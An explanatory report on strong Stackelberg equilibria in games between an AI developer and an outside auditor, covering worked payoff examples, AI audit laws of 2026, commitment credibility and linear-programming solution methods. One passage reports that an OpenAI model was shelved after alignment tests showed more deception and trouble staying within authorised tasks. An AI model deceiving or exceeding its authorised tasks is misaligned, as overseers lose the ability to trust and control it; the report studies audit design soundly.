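# Strong Stackelberg equilibrium in multi-round games between an AI developer and an auditor, and how far double-oracle search scales

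## Commitment, response and AI audits: the background

A Stackelberg game is a game-theory model of two parties who act in turn. The leader commits to a strategy it cannot take back, and the follower observes the commitment and chooses its own best response. Economists first used the model for competing firms, and security agencies later used it to schedule patrols. It can also describe an AI developer that commits to a policy for releasing its models and an outside auditor that knows the policy and decides what to test and what to object to. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment, assuming that a follower with several equally good responses picks the one the leader prefers.

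### Games, payoffs and equilibria

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that stands for how much the player values the outcome. Take a developer with a model to release. It can compile a full file of safety evidence or skip the work. An auditor has to rule on the release before it can find out whether the file exists, and it either approves the release or restricts it. Say the file costs the developer 1 unit, and approval is worth 2 units more to the developer than a restriction. The auditor gains 1 from a sound ruling (approving a documented release, or restricting an undocumented one) and nothing from an unsound one. With the developer's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

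| | Restrict | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| **No file** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **File** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The numbers come from a stock example in the field. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses them without the audit story.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy. If the developer is certain to skip the file, the auditor's best response is Restrict, which gives it a payoff of 1, while Approve gives it 0. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is No file and Restrict. The developer gets one unit more by skipping the file whatever the auditor does, so the auditor can predict this and restrict, and both get 1. File and Approve would give the developer 2 and leave the auditor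 no worse off, but it is not an equilibrium, because a developer who expected approval would skip the file.

Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. For example, a developer might compile the file for a randomly chosen half of its releases. Payoffs are then averages weighted by those probabilities. The auditor expects 0.5 from either ruling against this developer, so Restrict and Approve are both best responses.

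### From duopoly to airport patrols

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the leader-follower model in 1934, in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*. In his model of duopoly, a market with two sellers, one firm announces how much it will sell, and the other then sets its own quantity. Suppose the price equals 12 minus the total quantity on sale, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same moment, each sells 4 and earns 16. If one firm can commit first, it does best to sell 6. Its rival's best response is to sell 3, so the leader earns 18 and the rival earns 9. The leader's gain depends on being unable to change its quantity later, because once the rival has settled on 3, the leader would rather sell 4.5, and a rival that expected this would have sold more than 3.

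In the duopoly, the follower always has a single best response. In other games it may have several, and the leader's result can depend on which one it picks. Leitmann (1978), in *On generalized Stackelberg strategies*, extended the model to that case by having the leader choose a strategy that caps its costs whichever best response the follower picks. Later work on security mostly makes the opposite assumption, that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) cites Leitmann for this optimistic version as well, even though his leader prepares for the worst case.

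Police at Los Angeles International Airport began testing randomised security schedules in August 2007. They had too few officers to watch every road into the airport, and an attacker who watched a fixed schedule for a few weeks could plan around it. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues describe the program they built to address this. ARMOR treats the police as a leader who commits to a randomised schedule and the attacker as a follower who studies it. It gives more weight to places where an attack would do more harm. The program scheduled road checkpoints first and dog patrols from November 2007. The US Federal Air Marshals adopted a related system in 2009, and the Coast Guard began using another for patrols in the port of Boston in April 2011.

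In all of these uses, the inspector leads and the inspected party follows. The audit model in this report reverses the roles, so the developer commits first and the auditor inspecting it responds.

### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

Write x for a commitment by the leader, which may be a mixed strategy, and y for a response by the follower. Let u₁(x, y) and u₂(x, y) be the expected payoffs of leader and follower, and let BR(x) be the set of the follower's best responses to x:

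BR(x) = { y : u₂(x, y) ≥ u₂(x, y′) for every alternative y′ }

A strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) is a pair (x, y) that solves

maximise u₁(x, y) over all commitments x and all y in BR(x).

Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) give the definition in this form in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*. The formula maximises only the leader's payoff. The follower's interests enter through the constraint that y must lie in BR(x). Because the maximum runs over y as well as x, the formula also settles ties in the leader's favour. Korzhyk and colleagues express the same idea as three conditions, in which the follower's strategy is a rule that gives a response to every commitment the leader might make. The leader needs the whole rule to compare all its possible commitments before choosing one.

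In the evidence example, let p be the probability that the developer compiles the file. The auditor's expected payoff is p from approving and 1 − p from restricting, so Approve is a best response whenever p is at least one half. If the auditor approves, the developer's expected payoff is 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p, so the developer wants the smallest p that still secures approval, which is one half and yields 2.5. A developer who commits to compiling the file every time gets 2, and one who cannot commit gets 1. The result depends very little on how the tie at one half is broken. As Conitzer points out, a probability of 0.51 makes the follower strictly prefer the response the leader wants, and still yields 2.49.

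This commitment is best for the developer, but it lowers the auditor's expected payoff to 0.5, half of what the auditor gets in the Nash equilibrium. It works only if the auditor knows the probability that the developer compiles a file but can't see whether the release under review has one. If the auditor could see this, it would approve releases with a file and restrict the rest, and the developer could do no better than compile the file every time, for a payoff of 2.

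Commitment has no such power in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose the developer can strengthen one of two safeguards and the auditor has time to test one. The auditor wins 1 from the developer if it tests the weak safeguard and loses 1 to the developer if it tests the strong one. A developer who announces which safeguard it will strengthen is certain to lose. If it instead announces that it will choose by tossing a coin, its expected payoff is 0, the same as in the Nash equilibrium, where both sides toss coins.

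The reason is general. When u₂ = −u₁, the follower's best response to x is the response that hurts the leader most, so the leader's SSE payoff is the largest amount it can guarantee itself against a hostile reply:

max over x of min over y of u₁(x, y)

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that this equals the smallest amount to which the follower can hold the leader:

min over y of max over x of u₁(x, y)

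A Nash equilibrium must give the leader exactly that value. If the leader were getting less, it would switch to the strategy that guarantees the value, and if it were getting more, the follower would switch to the strategy that limits the leader to that value. How the follower breaks ties doesn't matter either, because any two responses with the same payoff for the follower also give the leader the same payoff.

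The argument breaks down in a general-sum game, where the players' interests only partly conflict. The follower's best response need not hurt the leader, and a commitment can steer the follower towards an outcome that the leader likes. Commitment cannot leave the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, because the leader could always commit to its own Nash strategy, and the follower would answer with a best response at least as good for the leader as the one in that equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a fuller version of this result that covers every case of ties. They also show that most of their conclusions fail once a third player joins, which makes them harder to apply to audits, where a regulator often backs the auditor.

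### External audits of AI developers in 2026

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines an AI audit as a structured evaluation that looks for risks and improves transparency by assessing how well models and methods meet stated criteria. Auditors include nonprofit laboratories such as Transluce and academics such as Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, nobody has yet settled what a rigorous audit involves.

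What an auditor can find depends on its access, and Casper and colleagues sort access into several kinds:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs to a system and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model samples its words.
- White-box access opens the whole system. The auditor can read the weights (the numbers that training has set) and can train the model further to look for dormant harmful abilities.
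- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

In early 2024, the publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading AI systems were mostly black-box. By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was proposing that outside evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as its own risk teams. They would be able to publish their findings, subject to redactions of security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material.

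American law is moving from disclosure towards compulsory audits. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets developers design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose the evidence for those practices, and gives public bodies the means to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require independent audits of the largest developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) sets out its terms. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must state the thresholds at which the developer will treat a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, and the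 safeguards it will then apply. Every year an independent auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other.

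Other states are still working out who qualifies as an auditor. California passed two further laws in 2026, which Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises. SB 813 begins the writing of standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars anyone outside it from conducting AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have told the White House that each will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The pledge is voluntary and, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

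These arrangements place audits at different points in a model's life. Illinois requires a yearly check on the company and a report before or at each major release. In that report, the developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. Amodei's evaluators would be present throughout.

### The audit as a Stackelberg game

In the model, the developer is the leader and commits to a deployment policy, which sets what it releases, with which safeguards, and what it does after a finding. The closest equivalent in current law is a published frontier AI framework. The developer writes it in advance, the auditor can read it, and in Illinois a developer that makes a material change must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Much of such a policy is conditional, of the form "if tests show this capability, we will add that safeguard". Bošanský and colleagues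 note that a leader who commits to such responses needs a way to make them credible. It is unclear whether the Illinois penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, are enough to do this for companies of this size.

The auditor is the follower, and it responds by choosing tests, findings and restrictions. The term "restrictions" is used loosely here, because an Illinois auditor can report a deviation and recommend a remedy, but only the attorney general can go to court over it. Since the model has only two players, it has to represent the attorney general in the payoffs, as a loss that the developer incurs with some probability after a bad report.

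The payoffs make the game general-sum. A developer wants revenue and low compliance costs, while an auditor wants to earn its fee and protect its reputation. The Transparency Coalition recalls how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on Enron's books. Both sides gain when the auditor correctly approves a safe model and lose when an approved model causes a disaster, so a commitment could change the outcome. Korzhyk and colleagues observe that in Stackelberg games generally, the follower needs to know only the commitment, but the leader needs to know the follower's payoffs.

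The model's usefulness depends on whether it describes real audits and whether anyone can compute its equilibrium at a realistic size. In a real audit, the policy may be vague or partly hidden, the auditor may be working for a client, and the same parties meet again the next year over a different system. For a single round, Conitzer shows that computing time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the payoff table. An audit with several rounds, chance events and facts that one side cannot see belongs to a class of games for which Bošanský and colleagues report that computing the equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Double-oracle search tries to avoid this difficulty by solving a small version of the game, adding the strategies that would do best against that solution, and repeating, in the hope of finishing long before it has written out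 the whole game.

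## Deciding who commits first, and whether the commitment binds

A player leads a Stackelberg game only if the other player can learn its strategy before acting and the leader cannot profitably change that strategy afterwards. Conitzer requires a leader who cannot backtrack and a follower who sees the commitment before moving. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) adds that the follower must be certain that the leader will stick to one strategy and must know exactly what it is. A developer is therefore not a leader if it keeps its release policy secret, or if it publishes the policy but would drop it as soon as the auditor had acted on it.

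The player who commits first is the leader, whether or not that player also acts first. A tax office that announces in January how it will pick returns for inspection leads the taxpayers, even though it opens no return until they have filed. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in AI training, where hostile annotators slip corrupted examples into the data. The annotators act before anyone checks their work, but the overseer leads because it has already fixed its policy for checking. Auditors of frontier models could also lead if California's new standards for verification organisations end up prescribing the tests, because developers would then be able to read the auditor's strategy before they build anything.

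The evidence example shows why a commitment has to bind. The developer's best commitment is to compile a file for half of its releases, which secures approval and yields 2.5. But once the auditor is approving every release, the developer can get 3 by never compiling a file. An auditor who expects this will restrict every release, and the developer's payoff falls back to 1. If a developer who cheats in this way pays a fine F with probability q on each release, the commitment holds when qF is at least 0.5. Cheating is hard to detect because the honest policy also leaves half of releases without a file. An honest developer would produce five releases in a row without a file about 3% of the time, so an auditor needs to see several releases before missing files count as evidence.

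### Models with the developer in the lead

Yang, Zhang and Zhu (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Auditing Differentially Private Algorithms with Epistemically Disparate Herd*, call the developer the leader, but the game they solve is closer to one in which nobody commits. The developer uses differential privacy, which adds noise to an algorithm's output so that it reveals little about any one person in the data. The "privacy budget" measures how much the output may reveal. The developer promises its users a certain budget but is tempted to exceed it, since a larger budget makes the results more accurate. The users act as auditors, and each gathers information at some cost to decide whether the developer has kept its promise, because they can see the promised budget but not the one in use.

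Yang and colleagues don't model a leader in the mathematics either. They work out the dishonest developer's best budget while holding the auditors' decision rule fixed, as in a simultaneous game, whereas a leader would account for how its choice changes that rule. They conclude that developers stay closer to their promises when auditors can gather information cheaply, although they state the opposite in one of the paper's remarks.

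In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) give the developer a real commitment to make. A laboratory has a new model that is good at finding software flaws, and it chooses how many weeks to keep the model from attackers while defenders have it. A window of zero weeks is an ordinary public release. The laboratory can also withhold the model from both sides. Attackers and defenders then race over a few vulnerabilities for up to 48 weeks. A defender has to detect the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a shipped patch. Each attempt at a step succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's model. The race is zero-sum, so it has a single value, which Landolt and colleagues compute by working backwards from the last week. The laboratory's payoff is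 the defender's welfare minus 0.05 for every week of delay.

Landolt and colleagues apply this to Anthropic's move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. The best head start for the defender is 24 weeks, which cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 compared with a public release. The benefit comes entirely from the head start. When both sides get each new model at the same time, going from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's welfare nearly unchanged. The success probabilities behind these figures are uncertain because they come from five expert personas played by GPT-5.1. Some head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the simulations that varied those estimates, so the finding that a head start helps seems more reliable than the specific figure of 24 weeks.

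The followers here are attackers and defenders, with no auditor among them. The model also assumes that the window binds the laboratory, although by the model's own logic the laboratory would sometimes want to break it. A shipped patch reaches all users after about nine weeks. If every patch is in place by week 15, another nine weeks of secrecy would lower the laboratory's payoff by 0.45 and protect nobody, so it would release early. If the patches are late, it may want to extend the window. Neither change need hurt the defenders, but either would mislead an attacker who relied on the announced date. In a similar early-access arrangement, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected partners Mythos Preview before its public release, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox during that time.

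Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, argue that policymakers should choose who moves first. They would let companies move first in civil uses such as shopping recommendations, where mistakes do little harm and regulators can't predict how the technology will develop. Regulators would move first in medicine, finance, driving and military uses, where mistakes can do great harm and companies don't bear all of it. Regulators would also move first for any system above a set capability threshold, because the most capable systems bring unprecedented risks. Under that last rule, the regulator should move first in a model of frontier audits.

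This view of who should lead is reasonable, but it doesn't establish who can. Even if a legislature wants the regulator to set the terms, the regulator may still end up reacting to whatever the company has already released. A company that is completely free to experiment has committed to nothing, so its freedom doesn't make it a leader.

### Models with the auditor in the lead

Most work on AI oversight follows airport security in having the inspector commit first. Kim and colleagues propose this for three tasks: checking training data, dividing reviewers among fields such as coding and medicine, and assigning models to jobs of different risk. They concede that nobody will be able to fully observe an auditing strategy, but argue that attackers can often learn parts of it, such as which annotators the overseer tends to recheck, and that a policy that works against a well-informed attacker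 should also work against a less informed one. This argument is sound when the attacker's gain is the overseer's loss, but less reliable in a general-sum game, where the leader may be counting on the follower to see the commitment and respond in a way that benefits both.

Burnat and Davidson (2026) work out such a game in full in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*. An auditor receives statistics about several kinds of harm, with noise added to protect the people in the data. A fixed total privacy budget limits how precise the statistics can be. The auditor announces how it will divide that budget and its capacity for follow-up investigations among the harms. The developer reads the announcement and then decides how much effort to put into reducing each harm.

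Their worked example has three harms, each of size 1 at the start, and the auditor cares three times as much about the first as about either of the others. If harm j gets a share πⱼ of the follow-up capacity and εⱼ of the privacy budget, which totals 3, its observability score is

ηⱼ = πⱼ(1 − e^(−εⱼ))

Effort mⱼ shrinks the harm to e^(−mⱼ) and costs the developer mⱼ²/2. The developer minimises the harm that the audit exposes plus the cost of its effort, which means that it raises mⱼ until ηⱼe^(−mⱼ) = mⱼ. It therefore works hardest on the harms that the auditor watches most closely. The auditor wants to minimise the observability gap, which is the harm that remains, weighted by how much the auditor cares about it and by how poorly the audit observes it:

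B = Σ wⱼ(1 − ηⱼ)e^(−mⱼ)

The first two rows of the table are Burnat and Davidson's. The other two follow from the same formulas.

| Auditor's allocation | Observability scores | Harm left after the developer responds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.211, 0.211, 0.211 | 0.838, 0.838, 0.838 | 3.308 |
| Follow-up 60/20/20, privacy budget 80/10/10 | 0.546, 0.052, 0.052 | 0.687, 0.952, 0.952 | 2.742 |
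| Both 60/20/20 | 0.501, 0.090, 0.090 | 0.703, 0.920, 0.920 | 2.728 |
| Everything on the first harm | 0.950, 0, 0 | 0.578, 1, 1 | 2.086 |

Moving from the even split to the second row cuts the gap by 17%, and all of the improvement comes from the auditor watching the most important harm more closely. The new allocation would have brought the gap down to 2.73 even if the developer had kept its effort where it was under the even split. Burnat and Davidson attribute the improvement to the auditor anticipating the developer's response. The developer does shift its effort to the first harm, as predicted, but this hardly affects the gap. The shift does reduce the weighted total of actual harm, from 4.19 to 3.97.

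The third row supports the same point, because an auditor who divides everything in proportion to importance, without considering the developer, does slightly better than the paper's allocation. An auditor who took the developer's effort as fixed would choose the allocation in the last row and do better still, but would completely ignore two of the three harms.

In separate synthetic tests, Burnat and Davidson put the value of anticipation at 13% to 20%, the margin by which their method beats an auditor who divides resources in proportion to importance. This may overstate the value, since a proportional split is not the best an auditor can do even against a developer who never responds. A fairer comparison would be with an auditor who optimises its allocation while taking the developer's effort as fixed.

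Burnat and Davidson prove that the developer's response can make things worse. Suppose a developer spends its entire harm-reduction budget on two equally severe harms. If the auditor watches one more closely, the developer moves effort towards that one. The gap is then larger than if the developer had divided its effort equally, provided that the less visible harm counts for at least as much in the gap as the other. They acknowledge that no one has tested whether real developers respond to announced audit plans at all.

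In *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026), neither the AI company nor the auditor commits at first. The paper studies machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular people's data from a trained model after they ask for deletion. The company decides how thoroughly to unlearn, knowing that thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate. The auditor decides how many tests to run and collects a fine if the model fails any of them. Neither sees the other's choice, which matches the unannounced inspections that European data-protection authorities carry out.

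Lin and colleagues then let the auditor announce the number of tests in advance, and its payoff always rises. The public may not share the gain, because an auditor that cares enough about fines net of costs announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company then unlearns less thoroughly. This auditor would also like to break its promise. Once the company has cut back on unlearning, the auditor could collect more in fines, net of costs, by running extra tests. The paper reports a gain of up to 2,549% for the auditor, but that figure compares announced testing with testing by an auditor that ignores the company's incentives altogether, so it doesn't measure the benefit of going first.

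In an audit of a frontier developer, the leader could be the developer, the auditor or neither. The developer leads if the auditor designs its tests after reading a policy that the developer can't easily change. The auditor leads if a public standard fixes the tests before the developer writes its policy. If each side settles its plans without knowing the other's, neither leads, and a Nash equilibrium describes the situation better than a Stackelberg one.

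### What could hold a developer to its policy

A published safety framework lets the auditor learn the developer's strategy, but the developer can usually rewrite it. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. A conditional rule like this can still be a commitment in the game-theoretic sense, since a strategy may depend on events, but the auditor has to be able to tell whether the condition has been met. Here, the auditor would also need to judge a competitor's safeguards.

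The timing of a revision matters more than whether one is possible. If the developer changes its policy before the auditor has chosen its tests, the auditor can respond to the new version and nothing is lost. A change does harm when it comes after the auditor has spent its time but before the model is released. Under the 30-day publication rule in Illinois, an auditor could spend a month testing against a policy that no longer applies. Requiring advance notice at least as long as an audit takes would fit the leader's role much better.

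Contracts can bind a developer more tightly, but only towards the other party. Yang and colleagues describe something like this, a privacy agreement under which a developer caught exceeding the promised budget pays a penalty. An auditor could also negotiate the right to see certain systems and publish its findings, as Amodei has proposed for evaluators at Anthropic. Someone still has to discover a breach and be willing to act on it, and an auditor hoping for next year's contract may prefer not to.

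Statutes add fines, which deter a violation only if the expected fine exceeds the profit from it. Illinois caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and far less for the largest developers. If a violation is discovered half the time, even the higher fine deters only a developer that would gain less than $1.5 million. Releasing a major model a few weeks early could easily be worth more than that.

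The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

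Maximum fines can overstate what a company should expect to pay, however. Lin and colleagues report that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data-protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, and that many of those fines later shrank. If the Commission fined AI companies as rarely, a maximum of €300 million would amount to an expected €3.9 million per investigation. Losing access to the European market would be harder to ignore. Both sanctions enforce only the duties in the AI Act, so a promise that goes beyond them still depends on the company's good will.

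### Whether companies have kept their promises

The record since 2025 is mixed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only about half of the available points. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. The scores rest on what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would score the same as one that broke it. This distinction matters less in a Stackelberg model, because an auditor can't respond to a commitment it has no way to check.

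Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 led to a more specific dispute. That August, TIME reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* on an open letter about the company's failure to publish safety information alongside the model. Google had signed an international transparency pledge in Seoul the year before. It published a model card, a summary of the model's abilities and tests, some weeks after the release. It had described the first version as experimental and maintained that it was honouring its commitments. Both sides could make a case because the pledge left room for argument about what counted as a release and when the information was due. A developer that can choose between readings after the fact keeps much of the freedom that a leader is supposed to give up.

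OpenAI also provides a clear example of a company holding back to its own disadvantage. In September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, and the Wall Street Journal's account mentioned more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

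The decision is good evidence that internal standards can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that a developer can act as the leader, since OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. An outside auditor would have needed to know beforehand which results would block the release. OpenAI also lost little by waiting, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Nobody has yet seen what a leading developer does when keeping a public promise would put it a year behind its competitors.

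### Regulators that can bind only part of their own conduct

A regulator may be able to commit to its standards but not to its inspections. The US Environmental Protection Agency can rely on emission limits written into federal law, but its inspection budget depends on what Congress grants each year, so it can't credibly promise to inspect a fixed share of firms. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, uses this example to motivate a model of such a regulator.

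In the model, a firm knows how cleanly it can operate and the regulator does not. The firm sends a report. The regulator may then pay for an inspection that reveals the truth, and then sets a pollution limit. The firm either accepts the limit or shuts down, in which case both sides get nothing. A regulator that could commit to both its inspections and its limits would not inspect the cleanest firms and would inspect those in the middle at random. It would reward those found to be honest with a looser limit than it would otherwise choose. It would not offer the dirtiest firms any limit they could accept.

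Such a regulator would be making two promises that it would later want to break. The first is to inspect at random, which sometimes means paying for an inspection it would rather skip, and a failure to randomize is hard to prove in court. The second is to reward a firm with a lax limit, even though the regulator now knows the firm could meet a stricter one.

Ahmadzadeh finds that committing to the standards alone recovers a good part of what is lost. The regulator announces that a firm in the middle group will face an impossibly strict limit unless the regulator inspects it. If the regulator then skips the inspection, the firm shuts down and the regulator loses the whole benefit of keeping it in business. The regulator therefore inspects even though it never promised to, and does as well as it could under full commitment without random inspections.

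Committing to inspections but not to standards works less well. The regulator may have to inspect dirty firms that it would rather turn away, because otherwise its refusal to serve the remaining ones would not be believable. It never does better than a regulator committed only to standards, and does equally well if inspection is cheap enough that neither would turn any firm away. Ahmadzadeh's example is the first phase of the EU's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007. The EU insisted on verified emissions reports, but national governments gave in to industry and handed out so many free allowances that the carbon price fell almost to zero.

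For AI, the nearest equivalent to the strict fallback would be a law that bars the sale of any new model until its audit is complete. A regulator that wanted the model on the market would have its own reason to finish the audit, even with an uncertain budget. The yearly audit in Illinois doesn't work this way, because it examines the company and is not tied to any one release.

The result also depends on inspections always uncovering the truth. Ahmadzadeh contrasts it with an earlier model by Banks (1989), in which inspections sometimes fail to reveal anything. In that model, all firms end up sending the same report, whether or not they have something to hide, so the regulator learns nothing from it. An AI audit can establish whether a safety file exists, so a strict fallback could work for that kind of requirement. It would be much less reliable for a rule about dangerous capabilities, because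 an auditor can search for them thoroughly and still miss them.

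## Solving the one-round game

Suppose that a developer can bind itself to a release policy, and that the auditor reads the policy before planning its review. The developer still has to work out which policy to choose. Take a developer that releases each model in one of two ways: Safe, with all its safeguards in place, or Fast, some weeks earlier and with some of them missing. The auditor gives each release either a Light review, which mostly means reading the developer's documents, or a Deep review, in which it runs its own tests. The payoffs below are invented, with the developer's first:

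| | Light | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Fast** | 5, −2 | 0, 1 |

A deep review delays a safe release and blocks a fast one, and earns the auditor 1 either way. A light review takes less work and earns the auditor 2 if the release was safe, but letting a fast release through damages the auditor's reputation and earns it −2. As in the evidence example, the auditor knows how often the developer cuts corners but not whether it did so on the release under review.

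### One linear program for each response

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the standard method for solving such games in 2006. The problem is awkward because the leader's payoff can jump when a tiny change in its commitment makes the follower switch actions. Their method avoids these jumps by considering the follower's actions one at a time. For each action b, it finds the commitment that gives the leader the highest payoff among all those that make b a best response. The leader then chooses the best of these commitments.

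Let x(a) be the probability that the leader puts on its action a. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, write the problem for a fixed b as follows:

maximise Σₐ x(a) u₁(a, b)

subject to

- Σₐ x(a) u₂(a, b) ≥ Σₐ x(a) u₂(a, b′) for every follower action b′
- Σₐ x(a) = 1
- x(a) ≥ 0 for every a

The objective is the leader's expected payoff when the follower plays b. The first constraint makes b a best response, and the other two make x a set of probabilities. Each line only adds up unknowns multiplied by known numbers, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

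The method can ignore mixed responses because a follower mixes only between best responses, and at least one of these gives the leader at least as much utility as the mixture. Some programs may have no solution because some actions are never a best response, but at least one program always has a solution because every commitment has a best response.

If the follower has m actions, the leader solves m programs, each with one unknown per leader action and about m comparisons, so the total time is polynomial too. Bošanský and colleagues contrast this with finding a Nash equilibrium of the same one-round game, which is PPAD-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. The Stackelberg problem is easier because only the follower's strategy has to be a best response.

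"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the payoff table, which can be huge. A developer that decides yes or no on each of 10 safeguards has 1,024 possible releases. An auditor that picks 5 tests from a list of 20 has 15,504 possible reviews. The table for this one round has almost 16 million cells, and the method must solve 15,504 programs. Audits with several rounds need a different formulation, usually a mixed-integer program built on a game tree.

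Conitzer and Korzhyk also merged all the programs into one. In the merged version, the leader draws a pair of actions at random, plays its own part and recommends the other to the follower, who must have no reason to disobey. With a single follower, the leader gains nothing by varying its recommendation from draw to draw. If it uses two recommendations, it can drop the one that gives it a lower average payoff and always make the other. On test games with 50 actions per player, the merged program was usually much faster than the separate ones, except on random zero-sum games. Preliminary runs on larger games suggested that it scales less well, which Conitzer and Korzhyk attributed to memory.

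The leader's best commitment never needs to mix more actions than the follower has, because a linear program that has a solution has one at a corner of the region its constraints allow. In a realistic audit, that could still mean a policy that mixes hundreds of release procedures, which no company could follow. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2024) limits the leader to a small number of actions. This limit makes the problem NP-hard, but it may reduce the leader's payoff only slightly. In random general-sum games with 80 actions per player, a leader using a little under half as many actions as the unrestricted optimum got about 90% of the gain that unrestricted mixing gives over the best single action. In those games, one player's payoff was always positive where the other's was negative, so the result may not carry over to a developer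 and an auditor whose interests are more aligned.

### The developer commits first

Let p be the probability that the developer releases Fast. A light review gives the auditor 2(1 − p) − 2p = 2 − 4p, and a deep review gives it 1. Light is therefore a best response when p is at most 1/4, and Deep is a best response when p is at least 1/4. That leaves two programs to solve:

- **Light:** maximise 3(1 − p) + 5p = 3 + 2p with p ≤ 1/4. The best choice is p = 1/4, which gives the developer 3.5.
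- **Deep:** maximise 1(1 − p) + 0p = 1 − p with p ≥ 1/4. The best choice is again p = 1/4, which gives the developer 0.75.

In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the developer commits to p = 1/4 and the auditor always does a light review. The auditor is indifferent at this value of p, so the developer gets 3.5 only if the auditor breaks the tie in the developer's favor.

A developer that commits to Safe every time gets 3, and the auditor gets 2. If the developer instead commits to releasing a quarter of its models fast, it gets 3.5 and the auditor gets 1. If it committed to Fast every time, the auditor would always do a deep review and the developer would get 0.

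If neither side can commit, no pair of fixed actions is stable. The developer releases fast if it expects a light review, but the auditor reviews deeply if it expects a fast release. Expecting a deep review, the developer plays safe, and the auditor then goes back to light reviews. The only Nash equilibrium is mixed. Let q be the probability of a light review. The developer expects 1 + 2q from Safe and 5q from Fast, so it is indifferent when q = 1/3 and expects 5/3 from either action. The auditor is indifferent when p = 1/4, and its expected payoff is 1.

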